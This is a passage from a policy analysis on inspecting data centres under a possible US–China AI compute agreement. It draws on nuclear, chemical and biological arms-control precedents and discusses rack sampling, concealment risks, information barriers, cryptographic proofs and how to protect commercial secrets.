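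*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reports that the IAEA's staff left managed access out of their first draft because older agreements already allowed a limited form of it. They added it after realising how much more information inspectors would be seeking. In the negotiations, South Africa wanted to protect commercial secrets and Belgium the security of its sites. Germany worried that inspectors who got a close look at centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, could help spread the technology they were supposed to contain.

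The German worry also applies to AI. In an agreement between the United States and China, neutral inspectors would come from other countries, and an inspector who learned how a leading laboratory trains its models could take that knowledge home. Both governments might want to prevent this even if they trusted each other's intentions.

The committee argued longest about how broad the grounds should be. Germany proposed adding "classified" information, and Australia proposed adding national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified, and the United States warned against letting everything become subject to managed access. Australia later opposed mentioning national security because the term could be interpreted in various ways. The final list was narrower, but it is only a partial safeguard because the state alone decides which items are commercially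 sensitive.

Greece wanted the article to make clear that the agency decides which activities are necessary. The chairman saw no need for this, because there was a general understanding that it would. The rule therefore appears only in the meeting records. Rivals disputing access to a locked hall may not share such an understanding, so an AI agreement would need to state the rule explicitly.

The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours when its inspectors are already on the site for another reason. Several states had asked for 48 hours or more. In 34 of 35 cases in field trials, inspectors who were already at a location got into other parts of the site within 15 minutes, though their hosts were presumably cooperative. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record on how a state and the agency could work out managed access in two hours. States may name sensitive places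 in advance but don't have to. South Africa considered advance lists impractical, but the agency's staff reported that states had used them easily in the trials and that the lists had prevented surprises.

### A right that no state has used

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, confirmed this in July 2025. Its director-general wrote in the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that states had also never requested the convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use. They had instead requested missions arranged case by case, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

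Countries have accused each other of violations without requesting challenge inspections. At the convention's annual conference in November 2026, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty and accused it of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Britain asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia accuses Ukraine of similar violations and asked for technical assistance in July 2025, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. It also sent Germany and other countries requests for clarification under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections. Russia's representative complained in July 2026 that they had not replied, according to Mail.ru's *Запад не хочет реагировать на запрос РФ о химических инцидентах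 на Украине*.

Part of the explanation may be that a challenge inspection needs a site, and the use of chemicals on a battlefield doesn't reveal one. The accusing government also has to describe the suspected violation and supply all appropriate information behind its concern, which could expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. An AI agreement would have this problem too, since evidence about a secret training run would often come from intelligence. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would help, because citing an anomaly in shared monitoring data wouldn't expose a secret source.

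The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some violations, but it is impossible to tell from the record, because a deterred violation looks the same as one that nobody planned. Although the OPCW trains its inspectors for these visits, nobody knows how the deadlines and substitutes in Part X would work against a host determined to hide something.

### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, protected secrets differently. Members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory, including military bases. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), the observed country got at least 72 hours' notice and could propose route changes only for safety reasons.

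The treaty limited what the sensors could see instead of closing territory. *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) allows cameras a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. At 30 centimetres an analyst can tell a tank from a truck but can't study the tank's fittings. Every sensor had to be of a type that all members could buy. A country that supplied the aircraft for a flight over its own territory had to equip it with every permitted kind of sensor, at the full capability allowed, so it couldn't offer a plane with a poor camera.

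An AI agreement could follow this model by installing the same meters in every data centre, civilian or military, and limiting their precision. A cheating government would then have no unmetered data centre in which to hide a run, but it could still try to keep the run within the meters' margin of error. Suppose the meters measure the chip-hours used at a site to within 5%. Over 90 days, a site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours, so about 1.1 million could go undetected, far less than the 6.9 million a threshold run needs. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 5% is 10.8 million chip-hours, more than enough for a run. The margin of error would therefore have to be a fixed number of chip-hours instead of a percentage, and even then small errors at many sites would add up.

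Open Skies also shows that states may close territory even if a treaty requires them to open it. Russia restricted flights near its border with the Georgian regions it controls, and in 2019 it refused a flight over a military exercise. The United States cited Russian violations when it left the treaty in 2020. Russia made accusations of its own and left in 2021. The treaty's limits on sensors didn't cause this dispute and couldn't prevent it.

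### Inspecting a shared data centre

Suppose the reference agreement adopts the chemical weapons rules with some changes for computers. A declared data centre has 1,000 racks with 32 H100-class chips each. Commercial tenants, including an AI laboratory, use 800 racks. The defence ministry rents the other 200, which are in a separate locked hall. Satellite images show that the site's cooling plant has been running at full power for three months, but the site's owner has declared no large run. A rival government requests an inspection.

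**Notice.** The host learns of the visit 12 hours before inspectors land. It cannot refuse the visit and has nothing to withhold yet, but a tenant could erase its records before the inspectors arrive. The agreement should require the operator to preserve job logs, power readings and network records from the moment of notice. The operator can keep these files and give the inspectors only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if someone changed the file. The closest duty in the chemical rules, recording vehicles that leave the site, may begin as late as 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, which would be too late for a data centre.

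**The perimeter.** The building is on the declared list, so its outer walls are not in dispute. The important boundary is the set of cables leaving the defence hall. The host may hide where the cables lead and what they carry. In return, it must let inspectors measure the volume of traffic, which shows whether the hall's chips could be training a model together with chips elsewhere.

The meters would not stop someone from taking a finished model off the site. Sending the 140-gigabyte model described earlier through a cable at 10 gigabits a second takes under two minutes. Someone could also carry it out on a drive, because the chemical rules exempt people and their personal cars from exit searches. This is tolerable for the reference agreement because inspectors want to know whether an undeclared run took place, and the computing records can show that without the model.

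**The briefing.** The host provides a scale map and marks what it considers sensitive. It may leave out which agency uses the defence hall and for what purpose, but it must state how many chips the hall contains, how much power they can draw and how they are connected. The laboratory may also ask the host to protect the layout of its cluster. The inspectors write a plan of their visit and show it to the host, but they don't say which racks they will examine because they haven't chosen them yet.

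**The count.** Staff clear the desks, log off the screens and cover the labels that identify customers. In the defence hall they may also cover the racks, as long as power cables and network connections stay visible. Inspectors count the covered racks and pick a few at random, and the host lifts each cover far enough for them to count the chips. If even this would reveal too much, a single inspector can count the chips. The host may not refuse entry and give a number instead.

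**The commercial racks.** The inspectors now draw 60 racks at random from the full list of 1,000. Suppose 48 of them are in the commercial halls. The operator may remove customers' names from the job records but must show when each job ran, how many chips it used and which other racks it ran on. The laboratory may withhold its training code, but in exchange it must let the inspectors test its account of the work, for example by rerunning a short piece of it on a computer that both sides trust.

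**The defence racks.** The other 12 racks are in the defence hall, and the ministry refuses to show any job records. The evidence it can offer instead depends on how the hall is wired. If fast links connect the racks only in groups of four, each group has 128 chips and would need more than six years to complete a threshold run. Inspectors can check the wiring by following the cables, without seeing any of the ministry's work. They also need some assurance that nobody rewired the hall after the notice, so the cabling should already have cameras or seals on it.

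If fast links connect all 200 racks, the wiring can't rule out a threshold run, so the ministry has to account for how the chips were used. The hall's 6,400 chips had 13.8 million chip-hours available over 90 days. A threshold run takes 6.9 million, or 5.6 million if the ministry trains unusually efficiently. The ministry must therefore document at least 8.2 million chip-hours, about 60% of the total. It can choose its least sensitive work for this, perhaps translation or logistics, and keep the remaining 40% secret. By checking a sample of what the ministry discloses, inspectors can rule out a threshold run in this hall during those 90 days. They can't rule out that the secret 40% was part of a larger run spread over several such halls, so the agreement also needs a limit on unexplained chip-hours across the country.

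**The report.** The inspectors leave after at most 84 hours and send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and may ask the inspectorate to remove confidential details unrelated to the agreement. It should not be able to remove the inspectors' assessment of how much access they got and whether it was enough for their task. The chemical weapons rules require this assessment in every report. Here the inspectors might report that they found no sign of an undeclared run in the commercial racks, and that the ministry had accounted for 8.2 million of its 13.8 million chip-hours.

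### Why the inspectors must choose the racks

The number 60 comes from a short calculation. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 racks, or 5%, are working on an undeclared run. They hold 1,600 chips, which could reach the threshold in about six months. A rack chosen at random has a 95% chance of being innocent, so the chance that all 60 are innocent is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The chance of finding at least one rack in breach is

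1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. It is slightly higher in practice, because inspectors wouldn't pick the same rack twice. For a run that used 100 racks, checking 29 would be enough to reach 95%.

Now suppose the host may close a fifth of the racks to inspectors, as it might in a building with a defence hall of this size. If it puts the whole run on the closed racks, the inspectors have no chance of finding a breach, whether they check 60 of the other 800 racks or all of them.

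Random selection is also better for a host with legitimate secrets. Inspectors who check 60 randomly chosen racks see 6% of the building and are very likely to catch the run. A host that instead closes a fifth of its racks and opens the rest may expose up to 80% of the building without showing whether the closed part contains a run.

The table shows how the rule for closing racks changes the result when inspectors check 60 racks and 50 of the 1,000 are in breach:

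| What the host may do | Chance of finding a breach |
|---|---|
| Close nothing | 95% |
| Refuse any 3 of the 60 racks after seeing which ones inspectors drew | 35% |
| Close a fifth of the racks in advance and offer nothing instead | 0% |
| Close a fifth, but allow a substitute test that catches half the breaches, with the 60 checks spread over the whole building | 78% |
| The same, with all 60 checks in the closed fifth | Over 99% |

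Three refusals reduce the chance of detection so much because a draw of 60 racks contains three in breach on average. The host knows which ones they are and refuses access to them, so inspectors find a breach only if the draw contains four or more. An agreement should require the host to name its sensitive racks before the draw, and the inspection report should list any later refusal as an open question.

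Even a mediocre substitute test restores most of what inspectors lose when racks are closed to them, especially if they can concentrate on those racks. This holds only if the test's errors are independent. A host that knows how to defeat the test will defeat it at every rack, making 60 tests no more useful than one. Two different tests, such as checking the wiring and measuring the power, would be harder to defeat than one test repeated.

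The calculation also assumes that the run stays on the same machines. Training software regularly saves its progress and can restart on other machines. With 84 hours for 60 racks, a single team working around the clock has 84 minutes per rack, so the operator could move the run before the team reaches it. The inspectors should freeze the records of all 60 racks at the same moment, immediately after the draw, and examine them afterwards.

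### How managed access fails

Delay is the simplest way to defeat an inspection. The chemical rules allow up to five days between notice and entry, which may be acceptable at a plant where contamination is hard to remove. But an AI operator can stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes, and five days is long enough to change a lot of wiring. Some delay isn't deliberate. By May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not designated the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies its teams could use. These members were required to make these arrangements, and for many of them the convention had been in force for decades. An AI agreement with two main parties would involve less paperwork, but it should settle visas, entry points and equipment before it takes effect.

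Hosts can also cover too much. An official who leaves a secret uncovered may lose their career, but nobody at home is likely to complain about an unnecessary cover. In a shared building, a laboratory might also persuade the ministry to call its racks sensitive. Each cover can look reasonable by itself, but together they can hide the cables the inspectors came to check. The agreement can counter this by listing the features that must always stay visible and requiring the report to state how many racks the host covered. If the host covered 20 racks last year and 200 this year, the rival government has reason to ask why.

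The hardest failure to prevent is an honest disagreement about whether the substitute evidence is good enough. The inspectors may think that the wiring of the defence hall proves little because someone could have changed it last week. The ministry may answer that its job records would reveal an intelligence operation, and both can be right. Under the chemical rules, the host has to make every reasonable effort to provide substitute evidence, but it also decides how much to reveal, and the inspectors can only describe the result in their report. Under the nuclear protocol, the IAEA decides which activities are necessary, which is a stronger power on paper, but its inspectors can't force their way in either. If the state refuses, the IAEA can only report that it was unable to reach a conclusion.

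Such an outcome may leave the rival government more suspicious than if there had been no inspection, as happened with Iraq. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which substitutes count and what result each must give. They could also agree on what happens if the host has no acceptable substitute. In the defence hall, for example, every chip-hour the ministry failed to document would count as available for an undeclared run. If it documented nothing, all 13.8 million chip-hours would count, enough for two runs at the threshold. The ministry would still be free to keep its records closed, but the host could not then claim to have shown that it was complying.

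## Protecting model weights and commercial secrets

An operator that keeps its job records closed must offer inspectors some other proof, and the strongest proofs use the laboratory's most valuable files. For example, repeating part of a training run uses the code, the data and saved weights, but inspectors need to know only whether the result matches the record. The technical problem is to have a machine process those files without revealing anything to people beyond whether the result matches.

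### What a leak would cost, and whom

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, remove its safeguards and adapt it | The developer, and the state that relied on its lead |
| Architecture (the layout of the model's calculations) and training code | Train similar models with less trial and error | The developer, until competitors find the same methods |
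| Training data | Copy the data, or learn what a specialised model is for | The developer, and anyone whose private or secret documents are in it |
| Customer data | Read what customers asked and what they were told | The customers, who never agreed to an inspection |
| Operating data, such as utilisation | Estimate the timing of the next model and spot shortages of chips | The developer and the state |

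DeepSeek, like some other developers, publishes the weights of its main models but keeps its training data secret. An inspector would gain nothing by copying those weights, so China might worry most about operating data, which would show how severe its chip shortage is. American laboratories that keep their best weights private would worry most about theft.

Commercial secrets tend to lose their sensitivity sooner than national-security secrets. Competitors may rediscover a training method within a year or two, and a company that loses one can in principle be compensated, but the name of an intelligence target can stay sensitive for decades. Inspectors could therefore wait for some commercial secrets to expire. A laboratory might give a vague account of a training run now and detailed records two years later. The records would arrive too late to warn anyone, but inspectors could use them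 to check whether the earlier account was true.

The company is also not a party to the agreement. Its government decides what a foreign rival may see, but the company bears much of the loss. Frontier weights complicate this division because, although they are commercial property, a foreign army could use them immediately after stealing them. Their protection therefore has to withstand an intelligence service.

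### Three claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence needed | Secret at risk | Protection available |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This run stayed below the threshold" | The run's chip-hours, and a test that the declared work really needed them | Training code, weights, training efficiency | Fingerprints of saved files, then a rerun of random samples on trusted computers |
| "This is the model that was tested" | A match between the weights in use and the weights that evaluators tested | Weights | A fingerprint checked by sealed hardware, or a mathematical proof |
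| "These chips ran only inference" | Network traffic, electrical measurements, and outputs that the declared model can reproduce | Customer data, utilisation, architecture | Meters with limited precision, and network devices that record only fingerprints |

The reference agreement depends on the claims about the threshold and about inference. The claim about a model's identity would matter more in an agreement on testing before release, which Bessent expected Washington and Beijing to discuss. That claim is probably the easiest of the three to establish. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss methods for establishing such claims. According to their summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and is also commercially useful, because developers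 want to know whether anyone has tampered with their models.

None of these claims covers chips that a state has failed to declare, so inspectors still need the inventories and searches described earlier, however good the protection is.

### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with warheads. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds a warhead, but the full measurement also contains clues to the warhead's design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that such measurements contain so much data that it is difficult to prove none of it is sensitive. An information barrier keeps the full measurement inside a sealed system, which compares it with an agreed standard and displays only the outcome, typically as a green or red light.

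The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The IAEA was to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning about their design. The proposed system would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Engineers built prototypes, but the three parties never used the system.

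Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 and designed their device together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear power and Britain played an inspecting state without nuclear weapons, with radioactive cobalt in place of the plutonium. The exercise showed that a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such an inspection without learning how to make the weapons. Because the two governments were friendly, it is weaker evidence about inspections between rivals.

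The host worries that an inspection device contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to falsely indicate compliance. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical devices, so that the inspectors can choose some at random to take apart and use the others. This works best for simple electronics. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, American and Russian negotiators never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of talks. The 2026 warhead method is meant to avoid this problem by removing the digital hardware that the two sides would otherwise have to authenticate.

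A barrier around an AI cluster could be fairly simple if it only had to process an electrical measurement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the current drawn by AI chips reveals what they are doing. A statistical classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for model families that were not in its training data. A sealed device could run this classifier and report only "inference" or "not inference".

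That is better than Scher and Thiergart's doubts about such measurements would suggest, but 97% accuracy is not enough for automatic accusations. Suppose a site with 1,000 racks runs only inference and the device reads each rack once a day. If 3% of the readings are wrong, inspectors get 2,700 false alarms in 90 days. Requiring several suspicious readings in a row would help only if the errors were independent.

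Inspectors could instead record the electrical signature of each permitted workload and later look for departures from it. Warhead inspectors use the same idea in template verification, which compares each item with a reference item. Both methods require inspectors to be sure that the reference is genuine. An AI operator could corrupt the reference signature by running some training while inspectors record it, so that the same training later looks normal.

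Power measurements also can't show exactly how much computation a chip has done, because the energy it uses per operation depends on its clock speed, the precision of the numbers and even the data. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes especially little energy. A forbidden run can therefore use less energy per operation than inspectors expect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a verifier with a power meter, declarations and reruns, but no sensors on site, can't reduce the uncertainty below a certain level. Better information about the precision and clock speed of the declared work would help, but an operator may consider those details commercially sensitive.

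### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can protect files without requiring both sides to trust a measuring device. The basic tool is a commitment, a more secure version of the fingerprints used to preserve the operator's records during the inspection. A developer combines a file with a secret random number and runs both through a standard mathematical function to produce a short code. The developer gives inspectors the code and keeps the file. If the developer later presents an altered file, it won't match the code. Because the random number is secret, inspectors can't test guesses about the file's contents against the code.

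A cryptographic commitment to a 140-gigabyte model can be only 32 bytes long. It proves that the developer hasn't changed the file since making the commitment, but not that the file was genuine to begin with or that the chips ever used it.

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to give evidence about the contents of a secret file without revealing it. The developer expresses a calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that the file satisfies them. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, while a cheating one has only a negligible chance of doing so. Nuclear researchers are considering the same tools. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads against treaty limits while keeping sensitive details secret.

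What such a proof establishes depends on the calculation it covers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three uses:

- A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input.
- A proof of the training steps shows that the developer carried out each update on the committed data and weights. The developer can combine the separate proofs into one certificate for the whole run.
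- A training audit proves a particular property of the training or the finished model, without proving every step of the arithmetic.

The term "proof of training" can be misleading because such a proof may not show how much computation the training used. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that its committed weights reach a claimed score on public text. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights or the intermediate calculations, though the developer does declare the model's architecture. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof does not depend on the number of training steps. This makes the proofs less computationally demanding, but also unsuitable for checking a compute threshold. A developer with efficient methods might reach the score with 10^24 FLOP and another might need 10^26, and both could produce valid proofs.

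A proof of every training step could establish how much computation a declared run used, but it couldn't rule out other training by the developer. Inspectors would also have to count chip-hours to check that no large block of computing remained unexplained.

Cost is the main reason nobody uses proofs on this scale. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as needing more research and development. It found working demonstrations for small models but no product from the four vendors it examined, and says that proofs for frontier models would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its design can handle DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Both can be right, because a design can support a large model in principle and still be far too slow for daily use. The AViD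 summary, however, reports that the gap has narrowed over the past two years, that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years, and that some groups are extending the method to prove how much computation was used in training.

Proofs that require less computation can reveal more information. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces computation by checking only parts of a calculation, but its proofs can expose intermediate values and possibly proprietary weights. Inspectors in a US–China agreement would need stronger privacy, as well as security against a cheater who can forge any record, but the paper leaves both to future work.

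Zero-knowledge proofs are also better suited to questions of arithmetic, such as whether a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations, than to questions of judgement, such as whether training code contains a dangerous new method. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies claims that depend on a judge's decision, such as a doctor's opinion of confidential medical records, and cites known limits on how compactly anyone can verify such claims. A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger, but its simplicity makes it easier to check without revealing secrets.

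### Rerunning part of the work

A rerun needs much less new mathematics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schemes in which the developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used, so that a verifier can replay parts of the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a detailed version for sealed hardware, which works roughly like this:

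1. During training, the developer records fingerprints of the weights and other intermediate values.
2. The verifier chooses one block of the run, consisting of some of the model's layers over some of the training steps.
3. The developer loads the saved files for that block into the sealed hardware, which checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The hardware repeats the calculation and compares its results with the recorded ones.
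5. It reports a pass if the difference is within an agreed tolerance, and otherwise a failure.

The hardware used to check a declared run needs to hold only part of the model at a time. The check must tolerate small differences in results because chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If the tolerance is too wide, a developer might be able to pass off different work as the declared run. The AViD summary describes a prototype that overcomes the problems caused by rounding for inference.

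A fairly small computer can do the checking. One-thousandth of a threshold run is 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100-class chips would complete in about three days at 40% utilisation. The rerun can also test how much chip time the declared work needed. If an operator says a permitted run took 6 million chip-hours, rerunning a thousandth of it on similar chips should take about 6,000. If it takes 3,000, the operator may have overstated the run's chip time to hide 3 million chip-hours of other work, nearly half of what a threshold run needs.

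But an operator could write code that behaves normally in the tested parts and does something else in between. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as an unsolved problem. They also want better estimates of how efficiently a given cluster could do a given job, because an operator could declare a deliberately slow program.

Harack and colleagues propose housing the checking computer in a data centre that both sides have examined and that can run calculations without exposing the inputs. They think rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable within a few years, given serious investment in such a facility and in specialised monitoring hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can guard. Either arrangement would collect files from the world's leading laboratories in one place, making it a very attractive target for spies. The operators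 should therefore delete each sample after testing it and load only part of a model's weights when that is enough.

### Chips and network devices that keep records

With confidential computing, some chips can already encrypt the data they are processing and sign a statement about the software they have loaded. This lets someone check remotely that the expected model is running in a protected environment. According to the AViD summary, current versions of confidential computing offer only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are generally impractical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

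The method also requires trust in the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, which is a serious obstacle between the United States and China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. American inspectors would be about as reluctant to rely on a signature from a Huawei chip in a Chinese government building.

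*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design called FlexHEG, in which an additional processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors the AI chips and keeps verifiable records of training. The processor could count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and support a claim that certain work did not take place. Publishing the processor's design would let both sides look for flaws, but they would still have to check that the manufactured device matched it.

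Network devices could let the verifier and the operator avoid having to trust each other's chips. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system in which all traffic from an isolated cluster passes through the verifier's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks a random output and asks the operator to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs could have produced it. More predictable outputs leave less room for hidden information, such as the weights of a secretly trained model.

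Suppose a cluster produces 10 billion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text) and that inspectors can't explain 0.1 bits of information in each. The operator could smuggle out at most a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, a day. At that rate, smuggling out a 140-gigabyte model would take about three years. This limit applies only to data sent over the network, not to drives that people carry out.

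*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a complete system of this type that governments could add quickly to existing data centres. Evidence passes from network taps to a closed environment for analysis, and the system controls what information can leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the recording stage, which supplies raw evidence for later checks of whether the work was correct and permitted.

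These systems are proposals and prototypes. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent most chip-based and network-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. This helps explain why designers still want inspectors on site. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), seven include on-site inspectors and fewer include cryptographic proof of training.

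### Harmless answers that add up

Even a perfect device reveals its answer. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which concerns checks on whether a person wrote a text, calculates how much a reliable yes-or-no test must disclose. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an honest person always passes and a cheat passes with probability α, each decision reveals at least

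1 − h(α/2) bits

where h measures the uncertainty that remains. For α = 1% this is about 0.95 bits, almost the whole of a one-bit answer. Applied to an AI inspection, an expected answer reveals less. If inspectors were already 99% sure that a site was complying, learning the truth would give them only 0.08 bits on average.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, which is harmless if inspectors ask one fixed question, but they can learn much more if they can choose a series of questions. Suppose they know that a laboratory's latest run used between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and may ask whether it was below any number they like. If they start in the middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, and halve the range with each answer, they will know the size of the run to within 4% after seven answers.

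Totals can also reveal secrets. If a government reports the combined unexplained chip-hours at twelve sites, and a separate report covers the eleven commercial ones, subtracting one total from the other gives the figure for the military site. Even a daily statement that a cluster was "busy" or "not busy" would show when the laboratory ran its experiments.

To limit such leaks, Daley wants monitoring systems to be filterable. An inspected state should be able to verify what a system collected, kept and disclosed, and not have to rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore anything irrelevant. The technical body that runs the system would have to:

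- specify what each method can reveal beyond the answer about compliance;
- test how much leaks when someone repeats questions or combines the answers with other data;
- limit how long it keeps information;
- give the inspected state evidence, which it can audit, of how the body handled its information.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He says this work doesn't show that a whole inspection system could filter what it reveals to a hostile state, which he regards as conjecture. Such a system also can't control what a state learns from its own spies and satellites.

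A system built for another setting already meets part of the audit requirement. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that lets users' data leave protected hardware only after it records what will leave, who will receive it and why. Users can read the log, and nobody can alter it without leaving evidence. In one test of AI agents, the logging added about 0.5% to the time each task took. An inspected laboratory could use a similar log to see every answer that left the checking computer. The log itself wouldn't block any of the seven revealing answers, but the laboratory could object after the second or third.

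Refusing to answer can also disclose information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies exchanges in which one AI system questions another, and finds that accurate answers can gradually expose information the task was meant to keep hidden. It recommends measuring total disclosure, including what an aborted exchange reveals. The simplest protection for the reference agreement is to fix the question, the threshold and the reporting dates in the treaty. Inspectors would be less able to follow up on a suspicion, so they would need a separate procedure for asking a limited number of additional questions.

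### Inspectors, nationality and export law

People will still install the devices, investigate failures and read reports. For this reason, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidential information. Inspectors may request only the information they need for their task, and staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The head of the inspectorate is responsible for the system, and a commission handles disputes between states over alleged breaches, but the organisation is not liable if a member of its staff leaks information.

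Five years of secrecy would protect most training methods for as long as they are useful. But a dispute commission could do little for a company whose weights had leaked, because punishing the inspector wouldn't undo the leak. Secrecy agreements are therefore reasonable protection for operating data but poor protection for anything a person could copy onto a drive.

Inspectors' nationality matters because they can take what they learn back to their own countries, as Germany feared in the nuclear talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's inspection agreements let a state object in advance to individual inspectors. A state can abuse this right. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, and the agency condemned the move as harmful to its work. An AI agreement could limit the number of objections and require a replacement with equal expertise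 within a few days. Suitable replacements may be scarce, because many people who understand frontier training have worked for the companies concerned.

Inspectors from a neutral body might be easier to accept than officials from the rival state. An arms-control study for Uppsala University found that institutions carry out a disproportionate share of inspections between adversaries, and concluded that their credibility matters. But under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the technical body would pass all the information it received or generated to the United States and China, to support their own checks. Under such a clause, any laboratory secret that reached the technical body would also reach the rival government, so secrets would have to be filtered out before the body received the data.

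Export law could prevent a visit even after both governments had agreed to it. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to its export controls, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. China also restricts exports of some AI technology, including certain recommendation algorithms. American regulations already contain an exception for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement should require each party to adopt a similar exception before the first inspection, because having to seek a licence for each inspection could delay a visit for months.

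### The biological weapons protocol

Concern about commercial secrets helped defeat an earlier inspection system. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected violations. American drug companies opposed routine visits because a production strain or a fermentation method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. A small sample of a microbe, like a copy of a model's weights, could give a rival a product that took years to develop.

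In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. It said the protocol would do little to improve confidence that others were complying and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Addressing either objection would have worsened the other, because more intrusive visits would have exposed more sensitive information, and better protection for companies would have made violations harder to find. The draft already gave hosts considerable control over access, which critics could cite as a reason the visits would achieve little.

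Disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure, so secrecy wasn't the only cause. Britain had held practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites in the 1990s and reported that managed access could protect commercial information, but these trials evidently weren't enough to persuade another country's industry. An AI agreement would have a better chance if, before governments began negotiating the text, laboratories on both sides had tried and failed to steal secrets from the proposed devices.

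### When secrecy is a pretext

An operator conducting a forbidden run has a strong incentive to describe it as a trade secret, and its request for confidentiality looks the same as an honest laboratory's.

Inspectors should test the files even when a laboratory claims secrecy, but the claim can change how they do it. A laboratory that says its code is too valuable to show can send a sample to the sealed computer. If it refuses that too, the chip-hours concerned should count as unexplained, as they would for the defence hall. This gives operators a way to protect their secrets and little to gain by exaggerating them.

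The operator must not be able to repeat a test in private until it gets a good result. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an automated auditor that examines confidential documents inside sealed hardware and issues a signed verdict. An unfavourable verdict carries the same cryptographic protection as a favourable one, and an attempt to manipulate the auditor becomes part of the signed record. The agreement should also require the hardware to record any test that the operator stops before it finishes.

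A panel could also review whether the material is really secret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes this for scientific papers about the safety of advanced models. A confidential panel of five to seven people would check whether the most sensitive material was sensitive enough to withhold from the public, and could order fuller disclosure. Authors could withhold some evidence even from the panel, but couldn't then base an important safety claim on it. In an inspection, a similar panel could reject a claim that a widely published training method was confidential, and the inspection report could omit any finding of compliance that depended on untested files.

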